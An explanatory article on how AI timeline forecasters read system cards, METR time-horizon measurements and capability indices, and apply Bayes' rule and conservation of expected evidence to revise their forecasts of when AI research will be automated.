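# How forecasters use system cards and technical reports to update AI timelines

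## What developers publish and what timeline forecasters predict

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the company tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it applied. An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a given milestone, such as being able to do all the work of an AI research laboratory. Forecasters read system cards closely because the companies that build the strongest models know more about the pace of progress than outsiders can measure, and the cards are one of the few places where these companies publish some of what they know.

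### The documents

Company staff write the system card, which normally comes out the same day as the model. Outside testers, some from governments, contribute results, but the company decides who gets access and draws the conclusions itself.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports. Each report covers all the company's models and explains how their abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards determine the overall level of risk. Anthropic does not issue a risk report with every model. However, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, requires it to publish a discussion of what has changed whenever a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. That discussion may appear in the system card. Forecasters therefore need both documents, because the card often describes changes from a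 baseline given in the risk report.

The rest are technical papers and posts, which developers publish on no fixed schedule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, was posted in November without an accompanying model. It gives month-by-month estimates of how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a current example of the format, is dated 7 April and runs to about 245 pages.

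| Part of the card | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10–15 | Training in outline; how Anthropic decided on release |
| Policy evaluations | 16–46 | Chemical and biological weapons; autonomy, including AI research |
| Cyber | 47–53 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Alignment assessment | 54–144 | Whether the model behaves as its developer intends |
| Model welfare | 145–183 | Whether the model might have experiences that matter morally |
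| Capabilities | 184–198 | Scores on public benchmarks |
| Impressions | 199–218 | Staff observations and sample outputs |
| Appendix | from 219 | Bias, user wellbeing, misuse of agents |

Most of what a timeline forecaster wants is in 14 of those pages (33 to 46). They contain the model's results on research tasks, a survey of Anthropic's staff, examples of work where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers, and a plot of capability over time. The plot uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not do this, but said it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

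Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared, and were already using the model daily by the time the card was published. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive security work, so most forecasters could read the card but could not try the model themselves.

Developers used to disclose more about how they trained their models. In its 2020 GPT-3 paper, OpenAI gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and listed the datasets used in training with the share of each. Outsiders could use this to estimate roughly how much computation the training had taken. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the size, data, hardware and computation, citing competition and safety. System cards have since grown much longer, and nearly all of the added material covers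 tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos Preview takes about a page, much of it about the company's web crawler, and describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews major cards section by section in his newsletter, found nothing importantly new in the training section and covered it in two sentences in *Claude Mythos*.

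When forecasters knew a model's size and training data, they could ask how much bigger the next model would be and how much similar increases had improved earlier models. Now most of the evidence is about what a finished model can do and how much its developers think it helps them.

### What a forecast states

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive, with some probability on "much later" and "never". News reports usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Two forecasters with the same median can still give very different probabilities that the milestone will arrive next year.

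The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes its median forecasts and revises them in public. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians were still two years apart, although they use the same model and much the same data.

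The Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could reach this point while the engineers still did valuable work that it could not. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is harder to reach, since research includes judging which experiments are worth running, a skill that people in the field call research taste. The project's later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AC and SAR are defined by what a company would choose and don't correspond to a score on any test, so a forecaster has to use the numbers in a system card to argue what that choice would be.

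Other writers forecast different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi distinguishes between the date when a capability exists, the date when it affects the physical world, and the date after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Forecasts can differ by years just because they refer to different events. They also depend on assumptions. For example, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters said in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

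### Why forecasters watch AI research

Of the many kinds of work AI could automate, forecasters single out AI research because of a feedback loop. If a company can hand much of its coding and experimentation to its models, the next model arrives sooner and can take on more of the work, which speeds up the one after it. Rodriguez describes roughly this loop in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI speeding up the development of later AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models the loop compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. *AI 2027* relies on the same loop. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to boost AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

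If that is right, the date of SAR largely determines the date of everything after it, and a forecaster can set aside the rest of the economy for now. But it may be wrong, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Anthropic similarly wrote in the Mythos Preview card, in a passage thezvi quotes, that with other inputs held constant it would expect to need far more than twice the staff to double the rate of progress. Much of the disagreement over timelines is about how severe this limit is, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes many premises of the argument as still hotly contested.

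### METR's time horizon

The measurement that forecasters lean on most comes from outside the companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, and its time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task in a suite, mostly software tasks. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for a task of any length. In symbols, if a task takes a person time *t*, the fitted probability is

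p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. METR reads off an 80 percent horizon from the same curve, and it is always shorter. The horizon is not the time for which a model can run; a model may finish a twelve-hour task in minutes.

METR's time horizon estimates have climbed very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives roughly 16 hours for the later Mythos Preview. By then, METR's test suite was running out of tasks that the models failed. The confidence interval for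 Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

METR has since extended the suite, and the horizons above all predate this update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents new evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new suite has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. For anyone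 forecasting SAR, that result probably matters more than another doubling on coding tasks, because designing a useful evaluation is representative of what researchers do.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimates for individual models. When METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though neither model had changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in those task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found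 that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The early rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly within that range, so the tenfold increase in horizon overstates the gain. For tasks longer than half an hour, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is close to the one METR assumes.

A more basic complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Figures from inside the companies suggest that these differences matter a good deal. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded unaided on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which would put the 50 percent horizon on its own work at roughly two hours. That is far below METR's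 figure of 16 hours, although the comparison is rough because a company's researchers know their own code and finish a given job faster than METR's testers would.

The AI Futures Project calls the time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, while accepting that the measure has flaws. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon required for an automated coder (AC) from three years of human work to one. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 500 times as long, or about nine doublings. At four months per doubling, the pace Kokotajlo assumed, that would take three years and end in early 2029. Forecasters who predict an earlier date have to assume that a shorter horizon is enough or that the doublings will speed up. The main reason to expect faster doublings is AI's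 growing role in AI research.

### The readers

The people who interpret these publications are a small, closely connected group. METR has about 30 staff and is funded mainly by private philanthropy, with free computing credits from the AI companies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the AI Futures Project has its office one floor above METR's. Ajeya Cotra, who has long forecast AI timelines, is now on METR's technical staff. Ryan Greenblatt, known for his work at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, publishes estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains the ECI and gathers data on models and computing power. These people constantly read one another's work, so when several of them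 change their predicted dates in the same month, it should count for less than if they had reached their forecasts independently.

Two sceptics are often cited, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the technology writer Ramez Naam. Marcus praised the care that went into METR's original tasks, but in *The latest AI scaling graph* he rejected the premise that the time a person needs is a sensible measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising but denies that they describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that at 80 percent success AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. He uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released figures of that kind. The most alarmed forecasts of late 2026 rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so to some extent the two camps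 are reading different companies' documents.

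## How new evidence should change a forecast

Forecasters already have a forecast when a new system card comes out, and they have to decide how far the card should change it. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which compares how well rival hypotheses predicted the new evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online mathematics guide, states it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

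The prior odds are the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses about AI progress, Fast and Slow, and gives Fast a probability of 25 percent. She thinks the chance of an automated coder (AC) by the end of 2028 is 60 percent if Fast is true and 10 percent if Slow is true. Her overall probability of an AC by then is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 22.5 percent.

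A developer then publishes a card for a new model that completed more than half of the company's research tasks. Before reading the card, the forecaster had judged that a score above half was 60 percent likely on Fast and 30 percent likely on Slow. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and since her prior odds were 1 to 3, her posterior odds are

1/3 × 0.6/0.3 = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 for Fast equal a 40 percent probability, so her forecast for AC by the end of 2028 rises to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30 percent.

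Suppose she had instead thought a score above half was 90 percent likely on both hypotheses, perhaps because the previous model had come close. The likelihood ratio would be 1 and her forecast would stay at 22.5 percent, even if the model seemed remarkable to people who had not been following the subject. Imprecise measurements also move the ratio towards 1. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that a forecaster who had expected 8 hours and one who had expected 30 could both say the result fitted their view.

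Forecasters consider many hypotheses, but the rule applies to each pair. Those who simulate thousands of possible futures can get a similar effect by discarding the runs that conflict with the new evidence. Choosing the likelihoods, 60 and 30 percent in the example, is the hard part because nobody can look them up. A forecaster who chooses them after seeing the score can justify almost any conclusion.

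It therefore helps to write down predictions in advance. Benjamin Todd did this for Claude Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, before METR had published a time horizon for the model. He noted that METR's results correlate well with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and inferred from Mythos's index score that its 80 percent horizon should be around 6 hours. The eventual figure was about 4 hours. Todd gives Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour, so if horizons had kept doubling every four months, Mythos would have reached about 1.5 hours. The figures are rough, but 4 hours is closer to Todd's prediction than to that trend, so the result still favours an unusually large jump.

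### Conservation of expected evidence

If the card in the example had reported a score of half or less, the forecaster should have shifted toward Slow, because a score that low was 70 percent likely under Slow and only 40 percent likely under Fast.

| Score on the card | Chance of this score, judged beforehand | Probability of Fast afterwards | Probability of AC by end of 2028 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
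| More than half | 37.5% | 40% | 30% |
| Half or less | 62.5% | 16% | 18% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 25% | 22.5% |

The averages in the bottom row equal the probabilities she started with. This is true whatever numbers one chooses, and LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a discussion forum, gives the principle its usual name. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

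P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The principle applies to the size of a change as well as its direction. In the example, the high score was less likely, so it moves the AC forecast further (up 7.5 points) than the low score would have (down 4.5).

A forecaster who expects the next release to shorten her timelines should shorten them now. If she shortens them after every impressive release and never lengthens them after a dull one, her original timelines were too long. A few changes in the same direction don't prove this, since they can happen by luck. If each release were equally likely to move her either way, she would shorten her timelines five times in a row about once in 32 tries. Forecasters can also easily forget to lengthen their timelines slightly after a quiet month. The AI Futures Project opened its April 2026 revision, which shortened its timelines, by reminding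 readers that it had promised to update in both directions.

The AI Futures Project applies the same logic to opinions inside the AI companies, where some researchers expect the automation of AI research even sooner than the group does. The group points out that if nobody at these companies thought AC possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the opinions of those who do must count at least slightly in its favour. The group gives these opinions little weight because many other researchers expect it to take longer.

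In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* led many forecasters to shorten their timelines. A major update doesn't always mean the earlier forecast was mistaken. A forecaster who has good reason to give a large acceleration a 10 percent chance will have to make a major update one time in ten. thezvi's comment that anyone making a major update must have been mistaken before is therefore too strict, but it does apply to people who had ignored public evidence. He pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card, six weeks earlier.

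### Greenblatt's GPT-5 update

A forecaster can reasonably lengthen timelines after a year of fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt did so in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025. At the start of that year, he had found some arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and were attempting much larger training runs. He had thought these might produce a 50 percent time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August.

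That didn't happen. METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 3 hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Progress was therefore roughly 50 percent faster than the historical rate, and even that might have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

| Full automation of AI research and development | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
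|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | about 25% | about 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | about 50% | 45% |

In odds, the first change is from 1:3 to about 1:5.7. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, meaning that Greenblatt considered what he had seen about half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not. For 2033 the ratio is 0.82, much closer to 1. One reason is that a year of progress at or above the trend also made an early plateau less likely. He saw a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure, but gave more weight to the absence of exceptionally fast progress.

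He also worked forward from the new evidence. At the 170-day doublings he now expected, models would need about four years to reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, and he gave that a chance of around 25 percent. After that, he expected automating research engineering to take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI research to take perhaps 3 to 18 months more. Automation by 2029 would require several of these steps to go unusually fast.

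Greenblatt lengthened his timelines because he had given real weight to faster doubling. Someone who had expected horizons to keep doubling every 210 days should have shortened their timelines on the same evidence.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run. This is a fair objection to updating on a single card. If OpenAI would release a modest model for commercial reasons under either hypothesis, a modest model is little evidence for one over the other. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's site that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had just prompted him to write up the year's evidence.

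Eight months later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he moved back, giving full automation by the end of 2028 a probability of perhaps 26 percent. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done significantly better than he expected. He did not think this meant much by itself, because some models are bound to improve by a lot, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years when it could easily check its own work. He now thought the time horizon on such projects was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from the 4 times he had previously expected.

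His probability for roughly the same date went from 25 percent to 15 and then back up to 26. He calls his numbers unstable and says he changed them moderately in the week before publishing. Still, we would hope to see revisions in both directions from a forecaster who takes account of disappointments.

A result that matches a forecaster's median estimate can still be a reason to change her forecast. Greenblatt believes that progress on time horizons will eventually become faster than exponential, and on these software projects this happened sooner than his median estimate. He says in a footnote that his timelines would have shortened even if it had happened exactly at his median date. Much of the probability he gave to late dates came from the chance that progress would be much slower than his median, and a result at the median removes some of that chance.

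### Further along or moving faster

A strong result can mean that AI is further along than the forecaster thought, or that it is advancing faster. Being further along leaves less progress to make before a milestone, while advancing faster shortens the time that the remaining progress will take. The same result can therefore have very different effects on a forecast, depending on how the forecaster interprets it.

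The capability plot in the Mythos Preview card shows the new model well above the earlier trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from the graph that the model gained about 8 points over Opus 4.6 in two months, which would previously have taken roughly six months. If this was a one-off jump, Anthropic is about four months ahead of its old schedule, and later milestones should arrive about four months sooner. But Anthropic also fitted a line that bends at Opus 4.5, where the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If that pace continued, a milestone four years away at the old rate would take a little over two years. With the bend at Opus 4.6 instead, the new rate is 67.4 points a year, though it is based on only two months of progress.

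To choose between these readings, a forecaster needs to explain the jump, and Todd considers four possible explanations. The first is that Mythos is a fluke or a case of Anthropic catching up after lagging behind. The second is that Anthropic increased its training compute by an amount it can't repeat. Neither would give much reason to expect faster progress in future. The third is that models are learning general skills that make each further gain easier, and the fourth is that AI is making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Either could keep progress fast. Todd finds the first two most plausible. He thinks existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI (artificial general intelligence), and to an intelligence explosion, in three to four years, but that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two.

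The AI Futures Project kept the two kinds of change separate in April. Its forecasters had previously estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend and partly because new models had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for AC to a third of its earlier value, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. The faster pace has a larger effect because it shortens the time needed for the nine doublings remaining after Mythos from about 49 months to 36.

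Evidence that AI is speeding up research can shorten a forecast mainly by showing that AI is further along than the forecaster thought. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers what he would conclude if AI really were as useful to Anthropic as having all its staff work four times faster, which he thinks very unlikely. His median for AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. He says in a footnote that this change would come almost entirely from learning that AI was further along, rather than from faster researchers building AC sooner. Models that helped this much would already have to be close to doing the job themselves.

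How capable AI is now also affects how fast it improves, because more capable models help build their successors. In his April post, Greenblatt said that learning AI was further along than he had thought also led him to expect faster progress during 2026. He warned against double-counting, since his forecast already assumed that progress would speed up as AI approached full automation of research. The new evidence moves that expected speed-up earlier, and adding a second speed-up would count the same evidence twice.

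### Double counting

Double counting is even easier when several organisations test the same model. The logarithmic version of the rule in Arbital's *Bayes' rule* shows why, because it adds each new piece of evidence to the logarithm of the odds. In the invented example, suppose that an outside test and a public index also gave the new model high scores, and that each had a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. Adding all three results in full would raise the odds of Fast from 1 to 3 up to 8 to 3, and its probability from 25 percent to 73 percent.

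That calculation is correct only if the three results are independent of one another once we assume Fast, and also once we assume Slow. They almost certainly aren't. Whatever made the model good at the company's research tasks probably made it good at the outside tester's tasks too, so anyone who had read the card would expect the other high scores under either hypothesis.

The forecaster should therefore ask how likely the outside result was given what the card had already reported. The ratio might then fall to 1.2 for the outside test and 1.1 for the index. Together, the three ratios would multiply the odds by 2.64 and bring the probability of Fast to 47 percent. The extra tests are still useful, because an outside tester might have found that the company's score was wrong or that the model had seen the answers in training. But they mostly confirm how good this model is and give little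 evidence about how soon a better one will follow.

Public measures of progress also overlap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, and finds a clear acceleration in several of them around the release of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and says it would like to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. Agreement among these measures is therefore good evidence about programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

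Measurements that look separate sometimes come from the same data. Todd contrasted Anthropic's index, on which Mythos was well ahead of the trend, with outside estimates that put it on trend on Epoch's index. A commenter pointed out that Ramez Naam had charted Mythos on Epoch's index by converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale. Todd also based his 6-hour prediction for METR's test on Anthropic's index. Until METR ran its own tests, all three figures depended on Anthropic's measurements of its own model.

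A strong result from a second model is usually better evidence than a second test of the first model. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 came from different companies, so when both did better than Greenblatt expected, a fluke in one company's training could not explain both results. The results were still not fully independent, because the two companies use similar methods and were both increasing their computing power at the time.

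## Reading benchmark scores and capability indices

The system card for a frontier model gives results on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark is informative for only a short time. At first almost every model fails it, then scores rise quickly, and within a year or two the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Forecasters therefore have to combine many benchmarks to see a trend over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for the whole industry. Anthropic has its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which it introduced with Mythos Preview to check whether its progress was speeding up.

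### How many scores become one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that one number can describe a model's capability and another a benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The score to expect from model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, because models master the tasks gradually. Examiners use similar formulas, known as item response theory, to compare students who took different exams. METR's formula for time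 horizons also has this form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty.

Suppose three invented benchmarks each have a slope of 3. Three models of increasing capability should then get these scores:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Model P (capability 2.0) | Model Q (2.5) | Model R (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |
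| Middle | 2 | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| Hard | 3 | 5% | 18% | 50% |

Anyone who knows the difficulties can work backwards from a score s to a capability:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

A score of 82 percent on Middle gives a capability of 2 + 1.5/3, or 2.5. The same formula shows why a nearly saturated test is of little use. On Easy, 99 percent implies a capability of 2.53 and 99.5 percent implies 2.76, so a single question on a 200-question test changes the estimate by 0.23. On Hard, going from 18 to 18.5 percent changes it by only 0.01.

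Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They looked for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise of the best models over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. The published ECI uses the same method with larger numbers.

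A single index score can't describe a model completely, but on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, predictions based on it explain 71 percent of the variation on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. People forecasting the automation of AI research presumably care more about the first kind of skill, and two models with the same index score can differ considerably on it. The index's weights are also somewhat arbitrary. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two halves and entered both, that benchmark would count roughly double.

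### Anthropic's version

Anthropic combines Epoch AI's public data with its own test results and fits a single statistical model to all of it. The April 2026 fit covered about 300 AI models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests appear in both datasets, so the link between them is weak, and Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Outsiders can apply the method to public benchmarks but can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

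Anthropic calculates its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contains 95 percent of the results. These bars are probably too narrow. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the data each time gives a spread half as wide as the usual standard error. The index is more complicated than an average, so the factor may differ, but refitting likely still understates the uncertainty. It also can't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share.

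Even so, the error bars on Mythos Preview were large. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were below the model's level, so, as with Model R on Easy, very different capabilities would produce almost the same score. Only a handful were hard enough to determine the model's position. Anthropic says it is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since another reasonable selection could have put Mythos higher or lower.

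### The slope-ratio test

To look for acceleration, Anthropic keeps only its frontier models, those that scored higher than every Claude model before them, and uses the best configuration of each. It plots their scores against time and fits one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means no acceleration. Anthropic repeats the calculation with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest release.

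For Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5, 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6, and somewhere in between with the third breakpoint. All three ratios depend on the same new data point, so they aren't independent measurements. With the break at Opus 4.5, the second line averages an ordinary step (Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6) with a very large one (Opus 4.6 to Mythos). With the break at Opus 4.6, it covers only the large step, which makes its slope extremely sensitive to dates. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later, that slope would have been about half as steep. *Over eight months of progress in two* mentions that the announcement may have come unusually early because Anthropic did not plan to sell the model, and so had less need to finish testing and safeguards first.

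Small samples produce false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar test on simulated data, it usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also gave false positives in 38 percent of the simulations without an acceleration. That rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. With a 38 percent false positive rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the test detects every real acceleration. A ratio of 2.6 would raise a forecaster's probability of acceleration from 25 percent to 47 percent.

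Anthropic's test differs in its details, so its false alarm rate may be higher or lower. The company sensibly checked whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, by refitting the index at each past release with only the data available on that date. It doesn't report the results for the earlier models, but it does say that the historical line had been steady enough for a real departure to be visible.

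Using real data for the whole industry, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. They connect the faster progress in that period with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of 2025, progress had not slowed to its old rate. A jump in scores can therefore be the start of a faster trend, but confirming this requires scores from later models.

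The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, came nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line rising 13.6 points a year through the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line, well within the error bars. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi took the result as confirmation that Mythos was above the trend line because it was a bigger model. That is plausible, since the Opus models are a smaller class and continued along the old trend. But the result is weak evidence about whether Mythos was speeding up Anthropic's research, because most of the work on Opus 4.7 must have been done before Mythos was available to help.

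Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio either, because it scored below Mythos and so was not a frontier model. The rule excludes such models because companies release smaller, cheaper ones all the time, and these don't mean that progress has slowed. But under this rule, a run of mediocre releases after a record also leaves the ratio unchanged, however long the run continues. A forecaster who watched only the slope ratio would shorten her timelines after a leap and never lengthen them afterwards, which violates conservation of expected evidence. She also needs to look at how far each new model is from the old line and how much time has passed since the last record.

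### Scores that move between cards

A model's AECI score changes from one system card to the next. Anthropic adds tests and models and then refits the whole index, so each card uses a slightly different scale.

| System card | Model | AECI | Benchmarks for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | about 161, read from the plot | not stated |
| Opus 4.7, April | Mythos Preview | about 159, read from the plot | not stated |
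| Opus 4.8, May | Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 11 |
| Opus 4.8, May | Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 11 |
| Opus 4.8, May | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 11 |
| Opus 5, July | Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 67 |
| Opus 5, July | Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 40 |

Mythos Preview's score fell by nearly 3 points between April and May, although the model had not changed. Part of the drop may be error in reading the plots, and part is due to Anthropic using only 11 tests in May, compared with 25 for earlier launches. Another possible cause is that, as Ho and colleagues point out, the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks while few models do well on them. A model that suddenly does well on such benchmarks gets a very high capability estimate, which may fall as more results arrive.

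As Anthropic notes, these shifts are well within its error bars, but 3 points is more than two months of progress at the old rate. Because only scores from the same card are comparable, a forecaster who compared April's figure for Mythos Preview with July's figure for Mythos 5 would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had made no progress between them.

Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Its central estimate was the highest Anthropic had measured, but the company left the model out of the slope calculation because it could not statistically distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the later slope, since it gained only 0.8 points in about six weeks. Anthropic did not interpret the result as a sign of further acceleration.

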